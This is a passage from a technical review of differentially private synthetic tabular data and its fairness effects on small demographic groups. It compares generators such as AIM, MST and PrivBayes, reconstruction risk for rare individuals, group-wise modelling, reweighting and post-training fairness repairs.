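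The MNIST results suggest that groups that resemble a small group can be affected as well. When the 8s were cut to a quarter of their usual number, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN data also did much worse on 2s, 5s and 9s, perhaps because these look like 8s. When the 8s were cut to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced none, even without privacy noise.

PATE-GAN can lose a minority even without noise, so its Matthew effect cannot come from noise alone. Each privacy method also appears in only one generator in this experiment, which makes it hard to separate the method's effect from the generator's.

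### Evidence from other generators

*Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* tested seven generators from the time of Ganev and colleagues' work or shortly afterwards. Its results for PrivBayes on Adult resemble the phantom-people example. At ε = 5, the share of women with a high income rose from 10.9% in the real data to 26.5% in the synthetic data, while the men's share rose from 30.3% to 34.2%. Yet a classifier trained on the synthetic data predicted a high income for only 0.4% of real women and 5.5% of real men, apparently because the synthetic high earners did not have the attributes of real ones.

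DP-GAN, a private GAN without votes tested in the same experiments, cut the women's positive rate to 6.1% and kept the men's at 30.7%. A classifier trained on its output predicted a high income for 19.9% of real women and 54.5% of real men, a gap of 34.6 points, compared with 18.9 for a classifier trained on real data. MST kept both groups' positive rates within 1.5 points of the real rates, but a classifier trained on its output had a gap of only 8.3 points because it predicted too few high incomes, especially among men.

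Testing on synthetic records would have hidden some of these problems. A classifier trained on records from a private CTGAN was 99.9% accurate for both sexes when the same generator supplied the test records, which contained almost no high earners. On real people's records, it was 88.9% accurate for women and 69.3% accurate for men.

AIM and MST are now the usual reference methods. Angelozzi and Arcolezi chose them in 2026 to represent private generators for tables. Andrey and colleagues tested both, along with PrivBayes, on their census data. These are the average TVDs over pairs of columns, for White men first and then Black men:

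| Generator | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.029 / 0.086 | 0.020 / 0.082 | 0.027 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.120 |
| MST | 0.079 / 0.163 | 0.076 / 0.161 | 0.076 / 0.160 | 0.076 / 0.160 |
| PrivBayes | 0.057 / 0.161 | 0.053 / 0.141 | 0.039 / 0.143 | – |

Privacy noise explains little of the racial gap here, and the generators' choice of dependencies seems to have mattered more. MST's errors hardly change with ε, and AIM's are lower at ε = 1 than without noise. That does not mean noise helps, since the noiseless version of AIM was custom and the experiments also used a shortened form of AIM's usual procedure. But the groups were large. White people outnumbered Black people about ten to one, yet even Black men had thousands of records, which would have limited the relative effect of the noise.

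Noise had a clearer effect on prediction. With AIM, AUC for Black men fell by 0.013 without noise and by 0.020 at ε = 1. For White men, it fell by 0.007 and 0.012. These losses are small, but noise increased them somewhat more for the smaller group. The privacy budget also made little difference in the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues. But neither set of results is strong evidence about groups of 50 or 500 people, for which noise can easily be the largest source of error.

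In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) compared five generators on three education datasets, one with only 395 students. They report that privacy and fairness may improve together while accuracy falls. DECAF balanced privacy and fairness best but had poor accuracy. Part of this pattern could arise because a classifier that predicts the same outcome for everyone has no parity gap.

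### Unusual people are easier to expose

Reducing the noise would make B's statistics more accurate, but it could also make members of B easier to identify. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, measured this risk with reconstruction attacks. The attacker knows some facts about a person in the real data, such as age and sex, and uses the released table to guess the rest. Correct guesses of rare values count for more in the score.

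The table shows results for 10,000 people from the Adult dataset. The second column is the average score for the 10% of people with the most unusual known attributes, divided by the average for everyone else. The other columns are average scores by race, and higher scores mean more exposure. Cell suppression is an older method that deletes risky values from real records.

| Release | Unusual ÷ typical | American Indian or Alaska Native | Black | White |
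|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 2.3 | 4.1 | 61.0 | 29.8 |
| TabDDPM | 3.4 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Synthpop | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

TabDDPM, a diffusion model without privacy noise, exposed American Indian and Alaska Native people seven times as much as White people. Because American Indian and Alaska Native people made up only 1.1% of the data, few synthetic records shared their attributes, and each of those records could identify one real person. Cell suppression protected this group by deleting most of their values, but it left Black people highly exposed.

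Golob and colleagues argue that privacy noise both protects rare groups and harms their statistics because it blurs relationships that attackers and analysts both need. That is persuasive for strong noise, but it cannot explain every result in the table. MST was nearly as protective at ε = 1,000, where there is hardly any noise, and Synthpop, which has no formal privacy guarantee, exposed unusual people no more than typical ones. A simple model may protect rare people because it cannot represent what is unusual about them. In wider tests of six private generators, Golob and colleagues found that reconstruction risk fell as ε dropped below 10 but changed little above 10.

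A smaller test with AIM also found good protection at ε = 10. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) tried to detect whether eight easily linked people were in two behavioural-health datasets by checking how close the nearest synthetic record was. The attack did little better than chance. But Golob and colleagues found that distance-based attacks can miss unusual people whose attributes a generator has learned without copying their records, so the result is weak evidence that the people most at risk are protected.

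### Protecting rare people by reducing their influence

Differential privacy sets one limit on privacy loss for everyone. A typical person's actual loss may be far below it, while an unusual person's can come close. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose giving unusual people extra protection by reducing their effect on the generator:

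1. Spend a tenth of the budget on noisy counts for each column.
2. Give each person a rarity score s, which is the sum over columns of −ln(estimated frequency of that person's value).
3. Set a threshold t at the 90th percentile of the scores. People at or below it have a weight of 1, and everyone else has a weight of exp(−γ(s − t)).
4. Multiply each person's contribution to the generator's statistics by that weight, add normally distributed noise to the totals and fit the generator to them.

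The amount of noise in the last step stays the same, so halving a person's weight halves the bound on their privacy loss from that step. With a total ε of 1, a person with weight w has an overall bound of 0.1 + 0.9w.

If the table has only the group and outcome columns and we ignore the noise, we can easily calculate how the weights affect B. With γ = 0.5, the mildest setting that Asiaee and colleagues tried, everyone in A keeps a weight of 1, while B's negative cases get 0.36 and its positive cases 0.23. The privacy bounds for B's negative and positive cases improve from 1 to 0.42 and 0.31, respectively. But in the generator's input, B now counts as 173 people instead of 500, and its positive cases count as 11.5 instead of 50. B's share of the table falls from 5% to 1.8%, and its positive rate falls from 10% to 6.6%.

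The gain in measured privacy was small. Asiaee and colleagues tested an attacker's advantage in detecting whether someone's record was in the training data, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. On simulated data with planted outliers, the advantage against the most unusual tenth of people fell from 0.760 to 0.728 at ε = 4. It fell modestly on a breast-cancer dataset at larger ε, but did not fall consistently on the Adult or German credit datasets. The formal bound still holds in those cases. The weights did not reliably stop this attack, perhaps because it exploited combinations of columns while the rarity score is calculated one column at a time.

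Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may make the data less accurate for minorities. They call γ a "policy knob" and recommend reporting accuracy by subgroup alongside the privacy results. An owner could correct part of this loss without using more privacy budget, because the noisy counts from the first step include B's share and so let the owner sample the right number of records from B. But those counts cover one column at a time, so the owner cannot use them to restore B's positive rate.

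## Whether fitting each group separately survives privacy noise

A single generator trained on everyone learns mostly from group A. Group-wise modelling, also called stratification, trains a separate generator for each group and combines their output. This uses almost no extra privacy budget because the groups contain different people. But each generator has fewer records to learn from, and the noise in its counts is just as large as it would be for a single generator.

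### The algorithm and its privacy cost

Andrey and colleagues describe a procedure that works with any private generator. The owner has a total budget ε and sets aside a small fraction α of it for the group sizes:

1. Count the people in each group and add Laplace noise of scale 1/(αε) to each count.
2. Divide each noisy count by the sum of the noisy counts to get the groups' shares.
3. Choose the size of the synthetic table and randomly draw each group's number of records according to these shares.
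4. Fit a separate generator to each group's real records, each with a budget of (1 − α)ε.
5. Draw the required number of records from each generator, label them with their group and combine them.

The proof of privacy uses the three composition rules. Adding or removing one person changes one group's count by 1, so step 1 uses αε of the privacy budget. That person's record belongs to only one group, so it affects only one generator in step 4. By parallel composition, the generators together use (1 − α)ε, however many there are. By sequential composition, the total is αε + (1 − α)ε = ε. The other steps don't use the real records, so they use none of the budget.

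Andrey and colleagues set α to 0.01, so every group's generator gets 99% of the privacy budget. This requires that the groups not overlap. If an owner fitted one generator to women and another to Black people, Black women's records would affect both, and the two budgets would add up.

The total privacy budget also rises under the replacement definition of neighbouring tables. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) proves that the total is then the sum of the two largest group budgets, so two or more generators at ε = 1 have a total budget of 2. The same doubling applies to methods that don't model groups separately. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that any method with a budget of ε under the add-or-remove definition has a budget of 2ε under the replacement definition, because replacing a record means removing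 one and adding another.

Andrey and colleagues say that a tiny share of the budget is enough to preserve the group proportions, and this is true for their census groups of thousands of people. But at ε = 1, the average error in each count is 100 people, or 20% of B's 500 members. A group of 50 would get a negative count 30% of the time, and the procedure doesn't handle negative counts. Setting α = 0.1 would reduce the average error to 10 people and leave 90% of the budget for the generators.

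### What a small group gains and loses

In the home-ownership example, a shared generator gave B's homeowners and renters a pattern that came mostly from A. A generator fitted only to B's records cannot do this.

Measuring home ownership by outcome separately in groups A and B gives the same eight cells, with the same noise, as measuring one marginal of group, home ownership and outcome. So for a marginals-based generator, fitting each group separately is like adding the group column to every marginal, except that each group can have its own choice of marginals. Ordinary generators include the group column in only some marginals. Rosenblatt and colleagues, who defined parity error, suspect that leaving it out of the others explains much of the harm to small groups that earlier studies found.

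The disadvantage of fitting each group separately is that each generator has to learn shared patterns from fewer records. Suppose groups A and B have the same age profile. A single generator for both groups measures that profile on 10,000 people, so an error of 20 people in one age band is 0.2% of the total. The same error is 4% of the 500 people available to B's own generator.

Whether B benefits depends on which error is larger. For home ownership by outcome, using A's pattern causes a TVD of 0.19 within B. If B's own generator measures this marginal with an average error of b people in each of its four cells, the noise causes a TVD of about

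½ × 4b / 500 = b / 250.

With 20 marginals sharing ε = 1, b is 20 and the TVD is 0.08, so B's own generator is more accurate than one that ignores the difference between the groups. The two errors are equal when b is 47.5, or a total ε of about 0.42. Below that ε, B's own generator reproduces this marginal less accurately. For a group of 50 with the same rates, the errors are equal at an ε of roughly 4, about ten times higher.

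Noise also affects the choice of marginals. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.01 for this choice, a generator for the whole table picked the useful three-way marginal 12% of the time. Within B, measuring home ownership by outcome would correct an error of only 60 people, so B's generator would pick it 2.6% of the time, hardly more often than by chance. Missing it does less damage, though, because the TVD is 0.06 instead of 0.19 if B's generator gets the group's overall 10% rate right.

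### What the whole table loses

Rosenblatt and colleagues studied how much accuracy population statistics lose when an owner builds them from separate group estimates. Their theory covers averages. Suppose k groups have sizes n₁ to nₖ, which add up to n. The private average for group i has Laplace noise of scale cᵢ/(nᵢε), where cᵢ is the width of the range to which the method limits each person's value. The population estimate weights each group by its share:

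estimate = Σ (nᵢ/n) × (private average for group i).

Multiplying the noise scale by nᵢ/n gives cᵢ/(nε), so the group's size cancels out except for its effect on cᵢ. A small group therefore adds about as much noise to the population average as a large one. Independent errors partly offset each other, so k of them together are only about √k times as large as one. This is the source of the worst-case bound. Leaving out constants and the terms for the probability of failure, the error is at most

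√k × (R + √log(n/k)) / (nε),

where R is a limit on the size of the true averages. With 18 groups, √k is 4.2. If noise shifts a total by 1 person in a table of 200,000, raising that error to about 4 people hardly matters.

Uneven group sizes lower the bound, because cᵢ grows with √log nᵢ. Rosenblatt and colleagues assume that values follow a normal distribution, and larger groups need a wider range because they tend to contain more extreme values. The sum of log nᵢ over the groups is largest when all groups are the same size and falls when a few groups contain most of the people. For 196,967 New Yorkers in nine race categories, they estimate that the expected error is about 80% better than the worst case, relative to the best case.

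The actual sizes of those nine groups suggest a smaller saving. The logarithms of the sizes sum to 67, compared with 90 for nine equal groups. This part of the error depends on the square root of the sum, so it falls by only about 14%. Counts get no such saving. One person changes a count by at most 1 whatever the size of the group, so the noise in a population count grows by the full factor of √k.

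Estimating each group separately sometimes improves the estimate of the population average. People within a group often resemble each other more than the population as a whole, which makes the group's average easier to estimate. Rosenblatt and colleagues found such gains for some columns, including years of schooling, using an adaptive method that gradually narrows the range. Income was harder because a few people earn far more than the rest.

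### Three generators and up to 18 groups

The theory does not cover synthetic tables, because a generator fitted to each group may choose different marginals from one fitted to everyone. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore tested MST, AIM and GEM on the New York data, where the task was to predict employment. They split the records by sex, by race, or by both, which gave up to 18 groups, ranging in size from 70,881 White women to two Alaska Native men. They used six privacy budgets between ε = 0.01 and ε = 5 and trained five models for each setting.

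Group-wise modelling noticeably lowered the overall accuracy of employment classifiers only when ε was below 0.1. At ε = 1 and above, the difference was at most 2%. GEM gained most from group-wise modelling and had the lowest parity error at nearly every privacy budget. Rosenblatt and colleagues report that its parity error fell by at least 200%, but a non-negative error cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that GEM's original error was 200% higher than the new one, a fall of two-thirds, or that it was twice as high, a fall of half.

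Whether AIM benefited from fitting each group separately depended on the statistic used to measure parity error. For column averages, AIM fitted to the whole table did relatively well at small privacy budgets, and group-wise AIM did better at larger ones. For three-way marginals, group-wise AIM was much better below ε = 1, but splitting the data may have hurt at larger budgets.

Parity error gives all 18 groups equal weight, which makes these results hard to interpret. Eight of the groups have fewer than 300 members each and together contain only 829 people, or 0.4% of the table. The score is therefore very sensitive to tiny groups and is weak evidence about what happens to a group of several thousand.

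### The census experiment

Andrey and colleagues reported results for each group separately. They used the census data described earlier, with four groups defined by race and sex, and fitted the generators to 80% of the records. Black men, one of the two smaller groups, had roughly 18,000 training records. These are the results for Black men with one generator for everyone, followed by those with group-wise modelling:

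| Generator | Privacy budget | Average two-way TVD | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | ε = 1 | 0.086 → 0.081 | 0.020 → 0.026 |
| AIM | ε = 10 | 0.082 → 0.044 | 0.014 → 0.012 |
| AIM | ε = 100 | 0.110 → 0.029 | 0.014 → 0.009 |
| AIM | no noise | 0.120 → 0.030 | 0.013 → 0.014 |
| MST | ε = 1 | 0.163 → 0.164 | 0.080 → 0.167 |
| MST | ε = 10 | 0.161 → 0.078 | 0.081 → 0.159 |
| MST | no noise | 0.160 → 0.069 | 0.080 → 0.162 |
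| PrivBayes | ε = 1 | 0.161 → 0.108 | 0.025 → 0.038 |
| PrivBayes | ε = 10 | 0.141 → 0.068 | 0.024 → 0.025 |

With AIM at ε = 10, group-wise modelling nearly halved the TVD for Black men and cut the gap between Black and White men from 0.063 to 0.030. At ε = 1 it hardly changed either figure, and the loss of AUC for Black men grew by a quarter.

When MST fitted one generator to everyone, its error came mostly from its simple tree, not from privacy noise. Fitting a separate tree to each group removed more than half of the error at ε = 10, but at ε = 1 the noise cancelled the gain.

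Group-wise MST doubled the loss of AUC for Black men, even where it halved the TVD. This also happened without noise, so the tree fitted to Black men must have left out something the income classifier needed. Andrey and colleagues suggest that a model of the whole population may capture some useful relationships better. An owner who checked only TVD would miss a serious loss for anyone training a classifier on the table.

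Andrey and colleagues write that group-wise modelling does worse than a single generator at ε = 1. Their two-way results don't support such a strong statement. They compared three private generators on four groups, and in nine of the 12 cases group-wise modelling lowered the TVD. The statement fits AIM's more detailed marginals better, as these results for Black men at ε = 1 show:

| Columns in each marginal | One AIM generator | Group-wise AIM |
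|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.318 |

Group-wise AIM was better for single columns but worse for combinations of three or four, as expected, because noise distorts detailed marginals more. In the same study's tests on artificial data, with a minority of about 4,000 records and strong privacy, group-wise modelling also lowered accuracy and put the minority at a disadvantage.

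### Why the studies disagree about small budgets

Rosenblatt and colleagues consider group-wise modelling the safer choice when the budget is limited, while Andrey and colleagues call it unsuitable for strong privacy. They disagree partly because of whom they measured. For AIM at ε = 1, Andrey and colleagues found that the whole-population AUC loss grew only from 0.013 to 0.015. Rosenblatt and colleagues similarly reported small changes in overall accuracy. The damage appears only in the separate results for Black men and women.

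The choice of statistic also matters, but it doesn't explain the conflicting results for AIM. In the census experiment at ε = 1, separate models helped with single columns and hurt with three-way marginals. In the New York experiment, the relative advantage at small budgets was reversed for both statistics. Most of those small budgets are below 1, but the stronger noise should make three-way marginals from separate models worse, not better.

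Rosenblatt and colleagues assumed that the group sizes were public, whereas Andrey and colleagues used 1% of the privacy budget to measure them. This difference can't explain the census results, because at ε = 1 the average error of 100 people is only 0.6% of a group of 18,000, and errors in the groups' shares don't affect TVD within a group. Public sizes matter much more in the New York experiment. At ε = 0.01, using 1% of the budget to measure the sizes would give an average error of 10,000 people per group, which is more than the size of most of the 18 groups. The finding that population statistics remain accurate at such budgets therefore depends on already knowing the sizes. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect worse results without public sizes, and note that a particular hospital may have no public figures for its patients.

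Results conflict at large budgets. Group-wise AIM improved three-way marginals for Black men in the census data at ε = 10, while Rosenblatt and colleagues found that it could hurt when the budget was ample. The number of groups might explain this, since the majority's pattern may represent a group of only a few dozen people better than a separate model would, even at ε = 5. But tiny groups should also make separate models do worse at small budgets, and the New York results show the opposite.

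The versions of AIM may also have differed. To save computation, Andrey and colleagues planned only four rounds of measurement per column instead of the usual 16. Nobody seems to have run both designs with the same settings and statistics, so this part of the disagreement remains open. The census experiment is the most directly useful evidence because it shows each group's results. It supports separate AIM models for groups of many thousands at ε = 10, but only for simple statistics at ε = 1. Neither study isolates a group of 500, for which the noise would be far larger in relative terms.

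### Reweighting the finished table

An owner can also correct the generator's output without changing the generator. In the earlier example of phantom people, setting negative counts to zero raised B's share from 5% to 12.5% and its positive rate from 10% to 37%. The synthetic table of 10,000 records then has 1,250 members of B, of whom 458 are positive.

Suppose public figures show that B should have 500 members and A 9,500. The owner weights each B record by 500/1,250 = 0.4 and each A record by 9,500/8,750 = 1.09. This uses no privacy budget and restores B's 5% share, but B's positive rate is still 37%.

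To correct the rate, the owner needs information from the real records. Measuring group by outcome with ε = 0.1 gives an average error of 10 people per cell. Suppose the noisy counts for B are 60 positive and 440 negative. The owner then uses these weights:

| Records in B | Synthetic records | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 458 | 60 | 0.13 |
| Negative | 792 | 440 | 0.56 |

B's positive rate is now 12%, close to the true 10%. The owner can publish the weights, or use them as sampling probabilities to draw a new table that needs no weights.

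Reweighting restores the totals it targets, but the records inside each cell are still wrong, so it can't recover a relationship that the noise has obscured. Of every 550 positive members of B in the generator's counts, 500 came from noise. If half of those 500 are recorded as homeowners, the reweighted positive rate is 12.9% for B's homeowners and 11.1% for its renters, when it should be 16% and 4%.

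Reweighting also can't restore a group that is missing from the synthetic table, as happened with PATE-GAN, because there are no records to weight. *Private Post-GAN Boosting* (Neunhoeffer, Wu and Dwork, 2020) offers a partial workaround for GANs. It combines and reweights samples from the successive generators that appear during training, instead of using only the last one. If an earlier generator still produced members of B, their records could survive.

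Reweighting synthetic records is safer than applying the same method to real ones. Suppose a real sample contains two members of a group with a known total of 500, so each has a weight of 250. Removing one raises the other's weight to 500. According to the US Census Bureau's *Preliminary Report on Differentially Private Post-Stratification* (2023), such side effects can give one person unlimited influence on the result. With a private synthetic table and public totals, the weights depend on the real records only through output that is already private.

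The choice of target can also cause harm. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting used as a fairness correction can shift errors onto smaller groups where the outcome is more common. But reweighting may help if the recorded labels miss many of a group's true cases, which can happen when some groups are less likely to be screened or diagnosed.

### Matching selected statistics

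An owner often wants to correct several statistics that overlap, so that no simple ratio gives the weights. Wang, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2023), in *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures*, solve the general problem. Let q₁ to q_K be the chosen statistics, each computed from a single record and averaged over the table, and let a₁ to a_K be private estimates of their real values. The method has four steps:

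1. Measure the statistics on the real records with a separate budget, ε_post.
2. If no reweighting of the synthetic records can match all the noisy answers, replace them with the closest set that one can match.
3. Find the distribution closest to the synthetic one that matches each answer to within a small tolerance. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.
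4. Draw a new table from the synthetic records with the resulting weights.

Wang and colleagues prove that the weight of a record x is proportional to

exp(−Σ λₖ × (qₖ(x) − aₖ)).

The method finds only one number, λₖ, for each statistic, however many columns the table has. If the statistics are the shares of the group-by-outcome cells, the formula gives the same ratio weights as above. The total privacy budget is ε + ε_post.

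The method was tested with private generators on four datasets. The tests compared giving the generator the whole privacy budget of ε = 2 with splitting it equally between the generator and the correction. The correction targeted the correlations among the five columns most related to the outcome, and it reduced the error in them by 10–18% for AIM, 22–58% for MST and 11–83% for two private GANs. Classifiers trained on AIM's output were about as good with the correction as without it. With PATE-CTGAN on Adult, the classifier's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it finds positive cases without false alarms) rose from 0.37 to 0.50.

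The method therefore helps weak generators most, but even with AIM, using half the privacy budget for the correction was worthwhile for the statistics it targeted. Wang and colleagues suggest using the method to improve the records of population groups but did not test this.

*Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (2026) applies the same approach to the statistics needed to estimate a treatment's effect. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes it for synthetic text, with an example that splits a total privacy budget of ε = 10 into 9 for the generator and 1 for choosing which synthetic examples to keep.

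### Weights from a classifier

An owner who doesn't know which statistics are wrong can use a classifier to find differences. In *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ghalebikesabi, Wilde and colleagues (2021) train one to tell real records from synthetic ones. As in the image method of Choi and colleagues, they weight each record by the ratio of the classifier's two predicted probabilities, adjusted for the sizes of the two tables.

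The classifier is trained on real records, so it needs noise. One option is to add Laplace noise to the coefficients of a logistic regression. This makes the weights too high on average, because they are exponentials, and positive noise raises an exponential more than negative noise of the same size lowers it. If a column has the value x and the noise in its coefficient has scale ρ, that noise multiplies the weight by 1/(1 − ρ²x²) on average. Suppose the group column is 1 for B and 0 for A. With ρ = 0.5, the noise in that column's coefficient would make B's weights a third too high on average and leave A's unchanged. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues correct this by multiplying each weight by (1 − ρ²x²) for every column.

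A logistic regression can also miss the kind of error that harms B. In the home-ownership example, the generator that ignores the difference between the groups still reproduces B's share, the home-ownership rate and the overall positive rate. A logistic regression on those three columns would therefore give every record the same weight and leave the error in place. The owner would have to add combinations of columns or use a more flexible classifier, such as a neural network.

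Such weights gave mixed results. At ε = 1, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used a private neural network to weight PrivBayes's output. This raised the AUC of a classifier trained on the output from 0.76 to 0.90 on a banknote dataset, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 on breast-cancer data. They explain that when the synthetic data are already close to the real data, the extra variation from estimating noisy weights can cancel out the benefit. For private GANs, the discriminator can supply weights without using more privacy budget, and these weights nearly always helped. None of the reported results are for demographic groups, and in 2026 Bi and colleagues still listed subgroup fidelity as an open question for neural generators.

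For a very small group, correcting one or two totals may be more realistic than fitting a separate generator. Suppose a group has 50 members and its size is public. If the data owner reserves ε = 0.5 for the marginal of group by outcome, the average error in the group's positive count is 2 people, or 4 percentage points of its rate. If the group's own generator splits ε = 1 equally across 20 marginals, the average error in each cell is 20 people, or 40 percentage points. The corrected table would have a usable positive rate for the group, but the group's synthetic records would otherwise follow the patterns the generator learned from everyone else.

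## Whether to correct the table or the model trained on it

Suppose a lender wants to train a fair credit model on a private synthetic table. The table's owner can publish the most accurate table that the privacy budget allows and leave the lender to correct the model, or build a correction into the generator so that models trained on the table inherit it. The argument for correcting the model is that the lender knows what decisions it will make, whom they affect and which kind of fairness matters. But the owner won't know most of the table's users and cannot make them correct their models, which is the argument for correcting the table.

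### Eight ways to repair a classifier

Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight standard repairs, which act at three stages:

- **Before training.** Reweighing gives the training records different weights. The disparate impact remover shifts the other columns until their distributions are similar in both groups. Learned fair representations replace each record with a new one that hides the group.
- **During training.** Exponentiated gradient reduction trains the classifier repeatedly, adjusting the penalty for whatever unfairness remains. Grid search reduction tries a fixed set of penalties and keeps the best result.
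- **After training.** Reject-option classification and equalised-odds post-processing change some of the finished classifier's decisions. Calibrated equalised odds does the same but also tries to keep predicted risks in line with observed frequencies.

Reweighing, reject-option classification and equalised-odds post-processing did best. Reweighing gives each record in group s with outcome y the weight

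P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y).

In the running example, each of B's 50 positive cases gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.29 / 0.005 = 2.9, and each of its negative cases gets 0.79. The weights in A are close to 1. B's positive cases then count as 145 people out of 500, as in the equalised table, but no record has changed.

Reject-option classification changes only borderline decisions. For example, a lender might approve every applicant from the disadvantaged group whose predicted chance of repaying is between 40% and 60%, and refuse every other applicant in that range. The user mainly has to choose how wide the range should be.

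Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalised-odds post-processing in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They object to demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in A and unqualified people in B, as long as the approval rates match. This can easily happen when there is little training data for B. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ, whereas equalised odds allows one because it requires only equal true-positive and false-positive rates.

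With two groups, the repair requires choosing four numbers: the probability of a positive final decision for each combination of group and original decision. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the best values. Its only inputs are eight counts of the people with each combination of group, original decision and true outcome.

Suppose a classifier approves 60% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones in A, but 30% and 5% in B. The most accurate way to equalize these rates is to refuse half of A's approved applicants at random and leave B alone. Both groups then have rates of 30% and 5%. Accuracy falls from 81% to 76%, and the gap in approvals falls from 17.5 points to 5, but nobody in B gains a loan. If the classifier gives scores, the user can instead set a different cut-off for each group, which may reduce accuracy less.

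### Late repairs on real data

On real data, adjusting a finished model has been hard to beat. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models in 11 test settings based on six datasets. In each setting, they picked the most accurate model and gave each group its own cut-off. At every level of inequality they allowed, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, including those that had corrected the data or the training. Their main settings used American Community Survey tables of 0.6 to 2.3 million people, with four racial groups.

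Earlier comparisons had often favoured more complicated methods, which Cruz and Hardt blame on two errors. Researchers compared late repairs that made error rates exactly equal with methods that made them only roughly equal, and they compared methods built on models of different quality. To correct for the differences in quality, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each fairness-trained model by choosing the group cut-offs that made it most accurate, regardless of fairness. This showed how good its underlying scores were. On three of the five main tables, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so early corrections sometimes help for reasons unrelated to fairness.

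The theory behind adjusting a model's scores after training applies when those scores are already close to the best possible. The adjustment then produces a nearly optimal fair classifier. Cruz and Hardt think that strong models trained on large real tables probably meet this condition. A model trained on noisy synthetic records may not, so adjustments that work for models trained on real data may not work for it.

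### Repairs on private synthetic tables

Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested this with AIM and MST on Adult, COMPAS, the Utah survey data and an artificial dataset of 30,000 records with planted bias. They gave the generator 60% of each dataset's real records, kept 20% for tuning the late repairs and tested every classifier on the remaining 20%. They used 12 privacy budgets from ε = 0.05 to 20, three types of classifier and 20 random seeds.

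The table shows how the repairs changed the differences between groups for classifiers trained on data from AIM. It pools nearly 21,000 comparisons between repaired and unrepaired classifiers, covering all eight repairs.

| Difference between groups in | Average change | Comparisons in which it shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| True-positive rates | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
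| Accuracy | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

The repairs usually made approvals more equal across groups but accuracy less equal, which is a poor result for anyone who defines fairness as equal accuracy.

Among the individual repairs, learned fair representations nearly eliminated the gaps but lost the most accuracy. On COMPAS, they sometimes left only one of the two outcomes, so training failed. The disparate impact remover and grid search had little effect, and calibrated equalised odds was erratic. Exponentiated gradient reduction preserved accuracy but closed less of the gap. Trying 25 settings of each in-training method did not change the overall results.

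To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined usefulness U (accuracy or F1) and the gap g between groups into one score, where lower is better:

√(½ × (1 − U)² + ½ × g²).

The better of reject-option classification and equalised odds beat the best repair made before training in 72.8% of comparisons, and the best made during training in 79.2%. Its average advantage was 0.020 over the former and 0.029 over the latter. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, completely closing an 11-point gap would gain about 0.020. The reported p-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if thousands of runs on the same four datasets were independent evidence, so they overstate how certain we can be that the result would hold on another dataset.

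Angelozzi and Arcolezi explain that late repairs act on predictions, which keep some useful signal even when the training records are noisy. Earlier repairs have to learn a correction from the noisy records. The three best repairs also likely do well because they need little information. Reweighing uses four counts, equalised odds uses eight, and reject-option classification mainly needs the width of a band, whereas learned fair representations have to re-estimate every column.

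The four counts can still be misleading if the group is small. In the phantom-people example, privacy noise raised B's synthetic positive rate to 37% and A's to 32%. Reweighing would then give B's positive records a weight of 0.89, as if B were the favoured group, although B's real positive rate is 10%. The protected groups in the three real datasets are all far larger than B, so the benchmark could easily miss this failure.

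The generator's quality also limits what a repair can do. With MST, the repairs still reduced the gaps, but even at large budgets the classifiers remained much less useful than repaired classifiers trained on real data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore recommend combining AIM with a late repair.

### Tuning the repair without exposing people

In the main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the late repairs on real records outside the generator's training data. The privacy guarantee covers the people in the training data but not those in the tuning set. Most users of a public table would also have no such records to tune on.

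Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore ran a second test in which they gave 80% of the real records to the private generator and split its output into a training set and a tuning set. Reject-option classification and equalised odds still gave the best trade-offs, although noise in the tuning set had more effect below ε = 1. So the advantage of correcting predictions after training does not depend on real tuning records, at least for groups of this size.

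Even real tuning records may include too few members of a small group. In the running example, a fifth of the table contains about 100 members of B, only ten of them positive. If a classifier approves 30% of B's positive cases, an estimate of that rate from ten people has a standard error of about 14 points. The estimate could easily be 15% or 45%, and the repair would then equalise the groups' rates using the wrong figure.

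In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues worked out how privacy noise affects the same repair. They train a classifier without the group column, add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each of the eight counts and solve the linear program with the noisy counts. The scale has a 2 because changing one person's group changes two counts by 1 each. The privacy guarantee protects only people's group membership.

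Let n be the number of positive cases in whichever group has fewer, k the number of groups and L = ln(4k/β). With probability at least 1 − β, the noise widens the permitted difference in true-positive rates by at most

8L / (nε − 4L).

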